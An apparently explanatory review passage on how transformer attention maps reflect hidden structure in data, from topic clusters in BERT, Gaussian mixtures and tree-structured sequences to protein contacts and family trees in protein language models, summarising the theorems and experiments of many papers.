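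| Value matrix after training | Same word | Other words, same topic | Words from other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform topic blocks | 0.0076 | 0.0108 | 0.0069 |
| Diagonal | 0.0916 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 |

With the diagonal value matrix, other words from the same topic received less attention than words from different topics. A heat map sorted by topic would show dark squares, except for bright cells where a word is repeated. So whether topics appear as bright or dark squares depends on the value matrix, which a heat map doesn't show.

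Across all five training settings with block value matrices, other words from the same topic received 1.4 to 1.7 times as much attention as words from different topics. This ratio is far below the theoretical optimum, but these models were trained on short documents and with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, instead of squared loss. Li and colleagues excluded runs that ended with a high loss or a weak diagonal pattern, so the averages don't measure how often training produces each kind of model.

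### Topics stored in the embeddings

Theorem 1 considers the opposite case, in which only the embeddings are trained. Attention stays uniform and the value matrix leaves its input unchanged. The model uses the same embedding matrix to read words in and to turn its output into predictions, so the amount that one word adds to the prediction of another is the dot product of their embeddings. These dot products take the role of the value matrix. In the best solution at BERT's rates, a word's dot products with the words in its own topic add up to 1.16 more than its dot products with the words in any other topic.

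Every row of this model's heat map is flat, yet its embeddings can group the words by topic. Its loss was only slightly higher than that of a model in which every part was trained. So a model can learn the clusters even if its heat map has no blocks. To tell whether it has, an analyst would also have to examine the embeddings and the value matrix.

The theorem permits such groups but doesn't require them, because the total for a word's own topic includes its dot product with itself. An equally good solution makes all the embeddings perpendicular, so "frog" is no closer to "toad" than to "algebra". The model then gets each word's frequency directly from the document, which works because the document is infinitely long. Li and colleagues did find blocks in the dot products of models trained with two loss functions and two training algorithms. The diagonal pattern that perpendicular embeddings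 produce is a special case of these blocks.

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves a related result about word embeddings alone, without attention. It uses topic loadings, which measure how strongly a word is associated with each topic. If the embeddings reproduce a certain normalised table of probabilities for pairs of words, then words with similar topic loadings have similar embeddings.

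### Same-topic attention in pretrained models

Li and colleagues also tested BERT and four other language models of its generation. They fitted a standard topic model with 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia, removed common function words, kept only the most probable words in each topic, and assigned each word to a single topic. They then compared the average attention between different words from the same topic with the average attention between words from different topics.

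Sentence length can distort this comparison. The average weight is 0.1 in a ten-word sentence but 0.02 in a fifty-word one. Longer sentences usually contain more topics, so a larger share of their word pairs are cross-topic. Cross-topic pairs would therefore have lower weights on average even in an untrained model. To correct for this, Li and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its sentence and divided by 100, which gives every sentence the same average.

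The table shows the ratio of same-topic to different-topic attention after the correction. The columns give the number of words kept per topic, as a share of the vocabulary.

| Model | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| ALBERT | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| BART | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| RoBERTa | 1.40 | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Electra | 2.14 | 2.09 | 1.95 |
| Untrained BERT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

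The ratios fall as the topics include less typical words. They are also lower when a word may belong to several topics, at 1.13 to 1.23 for BERT and 1.48 to 1.70 for Electra. The models' embeddings reflect the topics too. In the single-topic comparison, average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, is 1.1 to 1.2 times as high within topics as across them for BERT, and 6.0 to 7.7 times as high for Electra.

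Comparing against an untrained BERT shows that the effect comes from training, but not that it comes from the mechanism in the theorems. Nearness in the text is another possible cause, as with Ermakov's block labels, because words on the same topic may tend to appear close together. The comparison cannot rule this out, since the untrained model has not learned to prefer nearby words either.

BERT's ratio is also small. In the four-token example with "frog" and "algebra", a ratio of 1.3 would give weights of about 0.28 and 0.22, and the map would look almost uniform. A few heads may have much clearer squares that don't show up in the average.

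Some words may also attract attention regardless of the topic. *LLM as Attention-Informed NTM and Topic Modeling as long-input Generation* (2025) corrects for this when extracting topics from a language model's attention. For each topic the model generates, it measures how much the topic's tokens attend to each word in the documents, then subtracts the average attention that word receives across all topics.

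### Topics or co-occurrence?

Words from the same topic often appear together, so the models may have learned nothing about topics beyond which words co-occur. Li and colleagues compared same-topic word pairs in BERT with an equal number of the word pairs that co-occur most often in Wikipedia.

| Average | 105 pairs | 435 pairs | 1,711 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, same topic | 0.00659 | 0.00621 | 0.00597 |
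| Attention, top co-occurring | 0.00751 | 0.00695 | 0.00677 |
| Embedding similarity, same topic | 0.468 | 0.461 | 0.425 |
| Embedding similarity, top co-occurring | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.323 |

The pairs that co-occur most received 12% to 14% more attention than the same-topic pairs, but had less similar embeddings. Li and colleagues conjecture that simple co-occurrence counts can't fully explain how either the embeddings or the attention weights reflect topics. The embedding results support this better than the attention results do. The attention results are what one would expect if attention mostly followed co-occurrence. A stronger test would compare same-topic and different-topic pairs that co-occur equally often. Li and colleagues call for data that better separate topic from co-occurrence.

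Raw counts are also just one measure of co-occurrence. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that word embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence matrix. This matrix is close to pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. Two rare words from one topic can score highly on this measure despite a low raw count, so embeddings could depend entirely on co-occurrence and still rank word pairs differently than raw counts do.

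### From topic models to natural text

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) criticises the earlier theory for relying on artificial language and partly frozen weights. Im, Oh and colleagues analysed models that learn to predict the next token in ordinary text, with all the weights trained together. Their transformer has several layers, a causal mask, positional information and residual connections, but no feed-forward networks.

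For small initial weights, they derived formulas for the weights early in training. After s steps with learning rate η, the output matrix has grown in proportion to sη, the value matrices in proportion to (sη)², and the combined key–query matrices in proportion to (sη)⁴. If sη is 0.02 after many small steps, the three scaling factors, including constants, are roughly 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002. Attention again develops last, and this result requires no assumption about topics.

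The formulas multiply these factors by statistics of the training text. The output matrix first learns which word tends to follow which. The value matrices combine this with information about which words appear earlier in the same passage. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the words most associated with "fish" in this way include "pond", "lake" and "water". The key–query matrices favour earlier tokens that help predict what comes next. Related words can therefore attract attention, but the theory contains no latent clusters and doesn't predict squares in a heat map.

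Im and colleagues tested the formulas on a three-layer model trained on TinyStories. With a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times higher, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100.

Im and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B, a language model with public snapshots from throughout its training. Because it has several heads per layer and feed-forward networks, they compared patterns of association between tokens instead of the weights. Early in training, the attention patterns closely matched the theory in every layer except the first. The match then weakened as training continued, starting with the earlier layers. Individual heads also became less alike, soonest in the middle of the three layers they examined head by head.

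## Gaussian clusters, nested groups and causal links

Topic models produce separate groups of words and ignore word order. Other generative processes produce clouds of points, small groups inside larger ones, or links between particular positions in a sequence. Attention encodes different things depending on the process, and some models store the groups in places that attention heat maps don't show.

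### Two heads for two Gaussian clusters

In *Attention-based clustering*, Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025) studied sequences of L points from a Gaussian mixture with two equally likely clusters. The two centres are perpendicular unit vectors in d dimensions, and the noise around them has variance σ² in every direction. Each point is one token, and the model is never given the cluster labels.

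The attention layer has two heads. Each head has a single trained vector μ of length one, which takes the place of both the query and the key matrix. The score for two points is the product of their components along μ. To keep the mathematics manageable, the heads have no softmax, so the scores act directly as weights. They can be negative and need not sum to one. The value vectors are the points themselves, and a head's output for point i is

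(2λ/L) Σ_j (x_i·μ)(μ·x_j) x_j

where λ is a scaling factor. If μ is the first cluster's centre and the noise is small, the score is close to 1 when both points belong to that cluster and close to 0 otherwise. For a point in the first cluster, the head returns roughly the average of that cluster's points. For a point in the second, it returns almost nothing. The layer adds the two heads' outputs, so if the other head's vector matches the second centre, every point comes out near the centre of its own cluster.

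Training minimises the average squared distance between each point and its output. If the output were always the true centre, this would be the error that k-means tries to reduce. A model that could copy its input would bring the distance to zero without finding any clusters. This layer can't copy its input when d is greater than two, because in a long sequence its output depends on a point only through that point's components along two vectors.

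Maulen-Soto and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small steps and a suitable λ brings the two vectors to the two centres, up to sign. The sign doesn't affect the output because μ appears twice in the formula. But the proof requires each head's vector to start perpendicular to both the other cluster's centre and the other head's vector, and choosing such a start requires already knowing the centres.

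The restriction matters because many pairs of vectors work equally well. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the layer's output depends only on the plane they span, so rotating them together within that plane doesn't change the output. The table gives the scores for noise-free points, first with each head's vector on a centre and then with both vectors rotated by 45 degrees.

| Pair of points | Head 1, on centre | Head 2, on centre | Sum | Head 1, turned | Head 2, turned | Sum |
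|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in cluster 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both in cluster 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One in each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

When the vectors are on the centres, each head's map shows one bright square. After the turn, the first head's map is uniform, yet the layer gives the same output as before for every input. In experiments without the special start, Maulen-Soto and colleagues found that each head learned a mixture of both centres.

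They fixed this by adding a penalty, the average of (μ₀·x)²(μ₁·x)², where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two heads' vectors. It is large when both heads respond strongly to the same points. In the noise-free example, it is 0 when the vectors lie on the centres and 0.25 after the turn. With a small penalty, training from random starts brought the vectors to within about 0.001 of the centres at σ = 0.3 and about 0.1 at σ = 1, where the clusters overlap heavily. The reconstruction task alone doesn't favour one cluster per head, so that division comes from the penalty or the special start.

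### A layer with nothing to train

Two fixed vectors are of little use if every sequence has its own pair of centres. Maulen-Soto and colleagues therefore considered d heads whose vectors are all perpendicular to each other. Together these heads equal a single head whose query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix. This matrix leaves a vector unchanged, so the score for two points is their dot product. The layer has no trainable weights.

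This dot product averages 1 for two different points in the same cluster and 0 for points in different clusters. A sorted map of the scores can therefore show squares even if the model has learned nothing. The squares are clearer when there is less noise. In 20 dimensions with σ = 0.3, the scores vary around their averages with a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the squares are visible but speckled. With σ = 1, the standard deviation is about 4.7, and it is almost impossible to tell from a single cell whether two points share a cluster.

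The output is steadier than the map because it averages over the whole sequence. For very long sequences and λ = 1/(1 + 2σ²), the layer keeps the part of each point that lies in the plane of the two centres and multiplies the rest by 2σ²/(1 + 2σ²). At σ = 0.3, this factor is about 0.15, and in 20 dimensions the total noise variance around each centre falls from 1.8 to about 0.22. The average output for each cluster is exactly its centre.

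Maulen-Soto and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable λ, this untrained layer reconstructs points with a lower error than replacing each point with its true centre. The error is lower because the output retains some of the point's own noise. That noise carries no information about which cluster the point came from, so the lower error doesn't make the layer better at clustering.

### What softmax adds

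Without softmax, the output for a long sequence is a fixed matrix multiplied by the attending point. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, kept softmax and worked out its effect on infinitely long prompts. If all clusters have the same shape and spread, the share of attention that a token z gives to cluster k is

α_k(z) = π_k exp(m_k·Uz) / Σ_l π_l exp(m_l·Uz)

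Here m_k is the centre of cluster k, π_k is the proportion of points in it, and U combines the query and key matrices. This share is the sum of the weights in the token's row over cluster k's columns, so the formula predicts the block structure. Suppose two equally large clusters have perpendicular centres of length one, and U is u times the identity matrix. A token at the first centre gives its own cluster 50% of its attention if u is 0, 73% if u is 1 and 98% if u is 4.

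The output is a linear function of the token plus an average of the centres weighted by these shares, with the value matrix applied to both. Because the shares depend on the token, softmax attention can select different clusters for different tokens, whereas linear attention always combines the clusters in their fixed proportions.

Some tasks require selection. To reconstruct a clean point from a noisy copy as accurately as possible, a model has to estimate which cluster the point came from. Gabet and colleagues study two round clusters of equal spread whose centres are equally far from the origin. They prove that two softmax heads can compute the best reconstruction exactly, while no network of linear attention layers can get arbitrarily close to it. In a two-dimensional test, gradient descent brought a two-head softmax layer close to the lowest possible error.

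Other tasks have real clusters but don't require selection. If the two clusters are classes with the same shape and spread, the best classifier is linear, and one softmax head can reproduce it from a prompt of labelled points. Unless the class means are mirror images, the attention shares can depend on the point in any way, because the value matrix can cancel their effect on the answer. Two optimal classifiers for the same data can therefore have heat maps where one shows class squares and the other doesn't.

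Gabet and colleagues also built by hand a layer with residual connections that reconstructs points optimally for any centres and proportions in their two-cluster setting. Its weights depend only on the spread of the clusters and the amount of noise, and it uses attention to get the centres from the prompt.

Repeating the reconstruction step can create or erase groups. Gabet and colleagues analysed two clusters that each consist of a single point, with noise of standard deviation ξ. If the two points are at most 2ξ apart, repeated reconstruction moves every input to their midpoint. If they are farther apart, almost every input moves to one of two separate positions. These positions are closer to the true cluster points when the separation is larger.

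### Clusters that don't appear as squares

Some transformers have separate tokens for the cluster centres. In *Leaner Transformers Can Easily Learn to Cluster*, Park, Clarkson and colleagues (2026) designed a smaller version of the earlier transformer that carries out k-means exactly. In its assignment step, each point attends only to the nearest centre. The map from points to centres has one bright cell per row, which marks the point's cluster, and points in the same cluster need not attend to each other.

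Researchers can also recover groups from a model's internal vectors without looking at attention. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer called MatrixFormer to fill in missing numbers in tables. Each cell is a token. In each of the model's eight blocks, a cell attends first to the cells in its row and then to those in its column.

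To test whether the model had picked up hidden groups, Saha and colleagues generated a table of 64 columns and 64 rows, with the rows in four groups of 16. Each group had a random profile of 64 numbers, and each row was its group's profile plus noise. The researchers shuffled the rows, hid 60% of the entries and gave the model no group labels. They then averaged the vectors of all the cells in each row and ran k-means on the averages with four clusters.

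They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for chance. The index rose from −0.014 before the first block to 1.000 after the eighth, although the model had never trained on a grouping task. However, this was a single table, and its groups were easy to tell apart because the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, while the profiles of two groups typically differed by more than 1 in each column.

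The procedure used no attention map. Information about other rows can reach a cell only through attention, so attention must have contributed to the result. But the experiment doesn't show whether any head's map has squares that match the four groups.

### Nested groups in a binary tree

In the processes so far, every group is on the same level. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) uses a process in which pairs of tokens belong to groups of four, which belong to groups of eight. It starts with one of four symbols, called the root. The root produces a pair of symbols with probabilities given by a random but fixed table, and each of those symbols produces another pair by the same table. After four rounds there are 16 symbols, called the leaves, and the transformer receives only these. Each pair has only one possible parent, so someone who knows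 the table can reconstruct the whole tree from its leaves.

A filter, k, removes the upper levels of this structure. The procedure generates the 2^k symbols at level k independently, given the root, then continues as usual below that level. Each symbol keeps the same probabilities as in the full tree, but strong correlations remain only within blocks of 2^(4−k) leaves.

For each value of k, Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a separate transformer with four layers and one head per layer to predict a masked leaf. They averaged the attention maps over 10,000 sequences, which is reasonable here because the groups always occupy the same positions.

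| Filter k | Leaves in each remaining block | Average attention after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | Nearly uniform |
| 3 | 2 | Mainly between nearest neighbours |
| 2 | 4 | Blocks of up to about 4 tokens |
| 1 | 8 | Blocks of up to about 8 tokens, with different layers covering different scales |
| 0 | 16 | Similar to k = 1 |

The maps for k = 0 and k = 1 are similar because the tree has the same shape in both cases. Only the probabilities at the first branching differ.

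This is stronger evidence of hidden groups than blocks in ordinary text, where nearness can produce a similar pattern. The architecture and sequence length stayed the same throughout, while the block size changed with the filter. Nearness and grouping would also produce different patterns within one map, because leaves 7 and 8 share a parent, while leaves 8 and 9 are just as close in the sequence but are related only through the root.

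#### Belief propagation

The best way to predict a masked leaf in this process is belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities along the branches of a tree. Suppose the right-hand leaf of a pair is B and the left-hand leaf is masked. One possible parent produces the pair AB with probability 0.6, another produces DB with probability 0.2, and no other parent produces a pair ending in B. If both parents are equally likely beforehand, the masked leaf is A with probability 0.75 and D with probability 0.25.

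The rest of the sequence also provides evidence about the parent. If it makes the first parent only 10% likely and the second 90%, the probabilities reverse to 0.25 for A and 0.75 for D. Belief propagation collects such evidence from the leaves up to the root, combining two branches at a time, and then sends it back down to the hidden leaf.

The trained transformers' probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation on sequences generated by the same process as the training data. The match was weaker, but still strong, on sequences of random symbols. During training, the predictions first resembled a version of belief propagation that uses only short-range structure, then versions that use more and more of the tree.

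#### Looking for the ancestors

Garnier-Brun and colleagues suggest that each layer of the transformer moves up one level of the tree. To test this, they froze a transformer trained on the full tree and took the vector of a single leaf after each layer. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict the leaf's ancestors from that vector. A probe could identify the leaf's parent after the first layer, its grandparent after the second, and so on, while accuracy was lower for ancestors further up.

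A leaf's own symbol isn't enough to determine its ancestors, so accurate predictions require information from the other leaves in the block. Probes on later layers did better on distant ancestors even though all the probes had the same training data, which suggests that they weren't just working out the ancestors themselves. The pattern persisted, with some loss of accuracy, when the researchers trained the probes only on the first and last positions and tested them on all 16. In transformers trained on filtered data, probes could recover ancestors accurately only up to the level of the filter. These results support the reading of the heat maps, although a probe can't show that the model uses the information it contains.

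#### Two limits on this reading

The maps are less clear when the same architecture learns to identify the root instead of a masked leaf. Blocks of about the expected size still appear, and these models also reach the best possible accuracy, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues couldn't find a clear division of work between the layers. The models' final step reads all 16 token vectors at once, so no single vector has to contain all the evidence. With enough data, transformers with fewer than four layers could also identify the root perfectly, so having one layer per level is convenient but not necessary.

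The second limit concerns the algorithm. Belief propagation normally requires a pass up the tree and another down it, which seems too much for four layers. Garnier-Brun and colleagues designed a transformer by hand that keeps extra information in each token's vector and uses only the upward pass. In each layer, a token attends to the neighbouring branch that merges with its own next. For example, leaves 1 and 2 attend to leaves 3 and 4 in the second layer, and the feed-forward network then combines the evidence.

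This design shows that four layers are enough and that the trained maps are compatible with belief propagation, but it doesn't describe the trained model exactly. For example, the design stores position and symbol information in separate parts of the vector, but nothing in training required that separation.

### Links to a parent token

In some sequences, tokens are linked individually instead of forming groups. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, studied a process in which each position has at most one parent, an earlier position on which its symbol depends. The parents are the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities between symbols change from one sequence to the next. The last token is random, and the model must predict what would follow it under that sequence's probabilities.

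A two-layer attention model can solve this task by looking up what happened earlier in the sequence. In the first layer, each token attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol. In the second layer, the last token attends to all tokens whose parent had the same symbol as the last token, and averages those tokens. If the last token is A, and the tokens with parent A were B three times and C once, the model predicts B with probability 0.75.

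The first layer's heat map then has one bright cell in the row of every token that has a parent. Apart from the rows of tokens without parents, the map shows the adjacency matrix, the table of which positions are linked. In this design the map also describes a real step in the computation, because the second layer uses the symbols that the first layer copied.

#### Why the gradient finds the parent

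Nichani and colleagues prove that training can find these links, and their proof depends on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The version they use is

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y)² / (P(x)P(y)) − 1

summed over all pairs of symbols. It is zero if the two variables are independent.

In the gradient for the first layer's attention scores, the entry linking a token to its parent is driven by the mutual information between the two. Entries for other positions are smaller because of the data processing inequality, which states that passing information through an intermediate step can't increase it. For example, a grandparent affects a token only through the parent, so it can't provide more information about the token than the parent does.

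For example, suppose there are two symbols and each token copies its parent's symbol with probability 0.9. Without the average over different probability tables, the driving term is 0.64 for the parent, about 0.51 for the grandparent and about 0.41 for the great-grandparent. The parent's score grows fastest, and because softmax makes the weights in each row sum to 1, the parent's weight grows at the expense of the others until it receives almost all the attention. A token without a parent continues to attend evenly to itself and all earlier tokens.

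Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't distinguish a parent from a child. The direction of the links comes from the causal mask and the assumption that parents always come before their children. Potts models, which researchers use for proteins, have undirected links.

#### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to a simplified model. Nichani and colleagues fixed most of the weights in the form they had seen in fully trained models, let the first layer's attention depend only on position, and trained the first layer before the second. With topic models, attention develops only after the value matrix, but here the values and outputs start in a useful form.

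The sequence must also contain enough independent evidence, which the proof measures by dividing the sequence's length by the largest number of leaves in any one tree of links. The proof therefore doesn't cover a sequence in which nearly every token depends directly on the first one, where a correct map would have a single bright column.

Nichani and colleagues also trained all the weights together on several graphs. In one experiment, with 20 positions and 10 symbols, the part of the first layer that compares positions again converged to the graph's adjacency matrix, while the layer's other entries stayed small. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the simplifications, at least on data of this kind.

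#### Tokens with several parents

If tokens have several parents, a single head that spreads its attention over them mixes their symbols. Nichani and colleagues constructed a model with one first-layer head per parent. In their training experiments, with two or three parents per token, each head learned a different set of parents. They didn't prove that this happens, because they would have had to explain how heads that start out alike come to differ.

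Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved such a result in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) by changing the training objective. With ordinary mutual information, several heads may attend to the same parent and miss others. Their objective ties each head to a different statistical relation between parent and child, which requires every parent to affect the child in a distinguishable way. With one version of this objective, the attention weights converge to the graph's adjacency matrix. They designed the objective to recover the graph, so the theorem doesn't show that a model trained to predict tokens would divide the parents among its heads in the same way.

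## Protein sequences: attention checked against known structure

In the artificial tasks, researchers could check an attention map because they had chosen the groups or links themselves. Proteins allow a similar check on natural data. Many protein language models train only on sequences, by filling in hidden parts. Biologists determine the shapes of proteins separately, for example with X-ray crystallography, so researchers can compare attention maps with measurements not used in training.

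### Contacts, families and family trees

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Each of the 20 common kinds has its own letter, so a protein can be written as a string in which every letter is a token. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that brings together amino acids from distant parts of the chain. Two amino acids are usually said to be in contact if they are within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other. Studies leave out pairs that are close along the chain, since these are near each other in any shape.

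A contact map marks every pair of positions in contact, and it has the same rows and columns as an attention heat map. Contacts link pairs of positions and don't divide the chain into groups, so they are more like links to parent tokens than like topics.

Proteins can be grouped into families that descend from a common ancestor. Members of a family usually keep a similar shape and function even as their sequences change. A multiple sequence alignment lists a family's sequences one below the other, with corresponding positions in the same column. The family's phylogenetic tree shows how the sequences branched off from their ancestors. Its branches are nested groups, like those in the binary-tree process.

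Contacts can be inferred from an alignment because touching amino acids evolve together. If one is replaced by a larger amino acid, for example, the protein may fold properly only if the other is replaced by a smaller one. Their columns in the alignment then vary together across the family, and a model can use one amino acid to predict the other.

### Heads that align with contacts

Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, looked for contacts in the attention of five protein models trained without structural information. For each head, they took the attention weights above 0.3 in 5,000 proteins and calculated the share that linked amino acids in contact. They counted a contact only if the two amino acids were at least six positions apart along the chain.

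In the best head of each model, this share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, while only 1.3% of all pairs were in contact. Each model had between 144 and 768 heads, but the result remained highly significant after correcting for choosing the best head.

The comparison with chance was less informative. Models with random weights produced no attention weights above 0.3, so Vig and colleagues instead used the trained models with the attention weights shuffled within each row. Shuffling also removes any preference for particular distances along the chain, so the comparison can't show how much of the agreement comes from heads that attend at distances where contacts are common. Later studies reduce this problem by testing only pairs at least 24 positions apart.

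A high share means that a head's strongest weights often fall on contacts, but the head may still miss most of the contacts. Vig and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely associative" and don't use it to explain the models' predictions.

### Attention between related sequences

MSA Transformer, another protein model, takes a whole alignment as input. Its row attention links positions within a sequence, while its column attention links different sequences at the same position. A column attention map therefore has one row and one column for each sequence, and could show branches of the family tree as squares.

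Lupo, Sgarbossa and Bitbol (2022), in *Protein language models trained on multiple sequence alignments learn phylogenetic relationships*, tested this on 15 families with 44 to 500 sequences each. They measured relatedness by Hamming distance, the fraction of positions at which two sequences differ. For each pair of sequences, they averaged the attention weights over all positions and both directions, which gave one number for each of the model's 144 heads. They then fitted the formula

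predicted distance = σ(β₀ + Σ_h β_h a_h)

Here a_h is the pair's average weight in head h, the β's are fitted numbers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

For each family, Lupo and colleagues fitted the formula to 70% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was above 0.84 in every family. When the sequences were sorted by family tree, the predicted distances formed blocks that closely matched those in the true distances.

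This is strong evidence that column attention reflects real groups, but unlike spectral clustering, the method relied on known distances to weight each head. Some heads attended more to similar sequences and others to dissimilar ones, so a plain average over heads could have blurred the groups.

A single formula fitted to 12 families worked less well. Its median R² over all 15 families was 0.60, and its R² values on the three families left out of the fitting were 0.60, 0.28 and 0.67. The correlation between predicted and true distances was at least 0.84 in every family, so the formula usually ranked the pairs well but sometimes got the scale wrong.

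Lupo and colleagues also repeated the test on a network with random weights. The median R² fell to 0.13, so most of the effect comes from training. But in the two families with the fewest sequences, the random network had almost the same R² as the trained one, although its correlations were lower. A random network can do better than chance because the distances can be calculated directly from the input, and even random weights tend to turn similar sequences into similar vectors.

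#### From distances to trees

Hamming distance is only a rough measure of evolutionary relatedness. In *Species phylogenetics using intraprotein residue dependence inferred with protein foundation models*, Alibutud, Mowlaei and Kumar (2026) built an evolutionary tree from each of MSA Transformer's column attention heads and compared the trees with accepted relationships between mammals.

For 20 proteins from human, macaque, rat and opossum, 91% of the trees were correct. For human, chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan, which are much harder to separate, 58% were correct, compared with 33% expected from guessing. With 34 species, the trees recovered an average of 39% of the correct groups. Maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, was generally more accurate.

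Alibutud and colleagues got similar results from a model that reads one sequence at a time. They measured how much the attention maps of two species' proteins differed, and the first layer's maps gave the most accurate trees. Attention in that layer depends on little more than the amino acids and their positions, so these trees may largely reflect ordinary differences between the sequences.

### The Potts model

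Two columns of an alignment can vary together even if their positions don't touch. Suppose position 1 touches position 2, position 2 touches position 3, and each touching pair matches 90% of the time. If each position has two possible letters, positions 1 and 3 match 82% of the time, although they affect each other only through position 2.

The Potts model, which comes from statistical physics, separates direct links from indirect ones. It gives a sequence x₁, …, x_L the probability

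P(x₁, …, x_L) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i(x_i) + Σ_{i<j} e_ij(x_i, x_j))

h_i(a) measures how much position i favours amino acid a. The coupling e_ij(a, b) measures how well a at position i goes with b at position j. In the example, the couplings for positions 1–2 and 2–3 explain all the correlations, so the coupling for 1–3 can be zero. Researchers fit the model to an alignment and predict contacts between the positions with the strongest couplings.

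#### A layer that learns the couplings

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, showed that one kind of attention layer has the same form as a Potts model. In their version, all pairs of positions share one table U of how well amino acids go together, and a number J_ij sets the strength of each link. The probability of amino acid a at a hidden position i is then

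P(x_i = a | the rest) ∝ exp(β Σ_j J_ij U(a, x_j))

where β sets the overall strength of the couplings.

In factored attention, the weights depend only on the positions and the values only on the amino acids. The theory of topic models by Li and colleagues did the reverse and left position out. A factored layer's output for amino acid a at position i is

Σ_j A_ij V(a, x_j)

Softmax turns these outputs into probabilities, so the two formulas match if A = βJ and V = U. Training the layer to fill in hidden amino acids is then the same as fitting the Potts model by pseudo-likelihood, an established method whose estimates converge to the true couplings as the data grows.

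Because of softmax, A can match J only if no coupling is negative and every position's couplings add up to the same total. That total need not be 1, because V can absorb an overall scale factor.

Rende and colleagues tested the result on 3,000 artificial sequences of 20 positions, with 20 letters and couplings J_ij of 0 or 1.

| Model | Predictions of hidden letters | Attention map |
|---|---|---|
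| One factored layer | As good as possible | Recovers the couplings |
| One standard layer | Worse than the best possible | Recovers the couplings partly |
| Three standard layers | Better than one standard layer | No single map to read off |

The three-layer model made better predictions but was harder to interpret, because several nonlinear layers don't combine into one attention map. The researchers averaged the maps of the last two layers instead.

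The factored layer's attention map reflects the data-generating process and, together with V, describes how the layer makes its predictions. But the map is the same for every input, so it can represent only one protein family. A model trained on many families needs attention that changes with the sequence.

#### When sequences share ancestors

Shared ancestry makes contacts harder to find, because related sequences inherit many of the same letters. Lupo and colleagues measured this with artificial sequences generated from Potts models, either independently or along a family tree. They treated the strongest couplings in the generating model as the true contacts. The table shows the average chance that a method scores a true contact above a pair that is not a contact, where guessing gives 0.5.

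| Method | Independent sequences | Sequences from a family tree |
|---|---|---|
| Newly fitted Potts model | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| MSA Transformer's row attention | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The Potts model did better than MSA Transformer on independent sequences, which exactly fit the Potts model's assumptions. When the sequences shared ancestry, the Potts model lost much more accuracy than MSA Transformer, which has separate attention steps for positions and for sequences.

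### Contacts from a single pass

*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (Thorstenson, 2026) compares attention with the Categorical Jacobian, a method for finding contacts. The method replaces each amino acid in turn with each of the 19 alternatives and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. This takes about 1,900 runs of the model for a protein of 100 amino acids.

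The attention method runs the model once. Thorstenson ranked the heads by how well they predicted contacts in 10 proteins of known structure, then averaged the maps of the best 10 heads. Before averaging, the method makes each map symmetric and subtracts the background expected from its row and column averages. Without this subtraction, a position that receives attention from all the others would seem to be in contact with all of them.

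The model may have seen a test protein or a close relative during training. Thorstenson therefore started with 553 proteins whose structures were released after the main models' training data was collected, and removed any with a close relative in a large sequence database. Only 56 remained, and 39 of those were long enough to use. Thorstenson used ten of the 39 to choose the heads and the other 29 to test them.

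For a protein of length L, each method picked its L/2 most likely contacts among pairs at least 24 positions apart. The table shows the share that were real.

| Model | Average of ten heads | Categorical Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| ESM-2 (3 billion parameters) | 0.463 | 0.369 |
| ProtT5-XL | 0.418 | 0.359 |
| ESM-1b | 0.348 | 0.289 |

ProtT5-XL needed a variant of the Jacobian that measures changes in internal vectors. All four rows use the same 29 proteins, so they aren't independent confirmations. The attention method also had an advantage because it used known contacts, which the Jacobian doesn't need. But choosing the heads on separate proteins avoids the inflated scores that come from picking the best layer on the test data.

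With the smaller ESM-2, both methods scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher on an older benchmark. Some of this difference may come from proteins the model had effectively memorised, and some from the new proteins being harder. Both methods also failed on two models with a causal mask, though these models differed from the others in several other ways.

The Jacobian measures how the model's output depends on its input, which an attention map alone doesn't show. Thorstenson found that the Jacobian and attention methods shared about three quarters of their top pairs of positions. Attention therefore often links positions that affect each other's predictions, but the overlap doesn't prove that the effect passes through the chosen heads.

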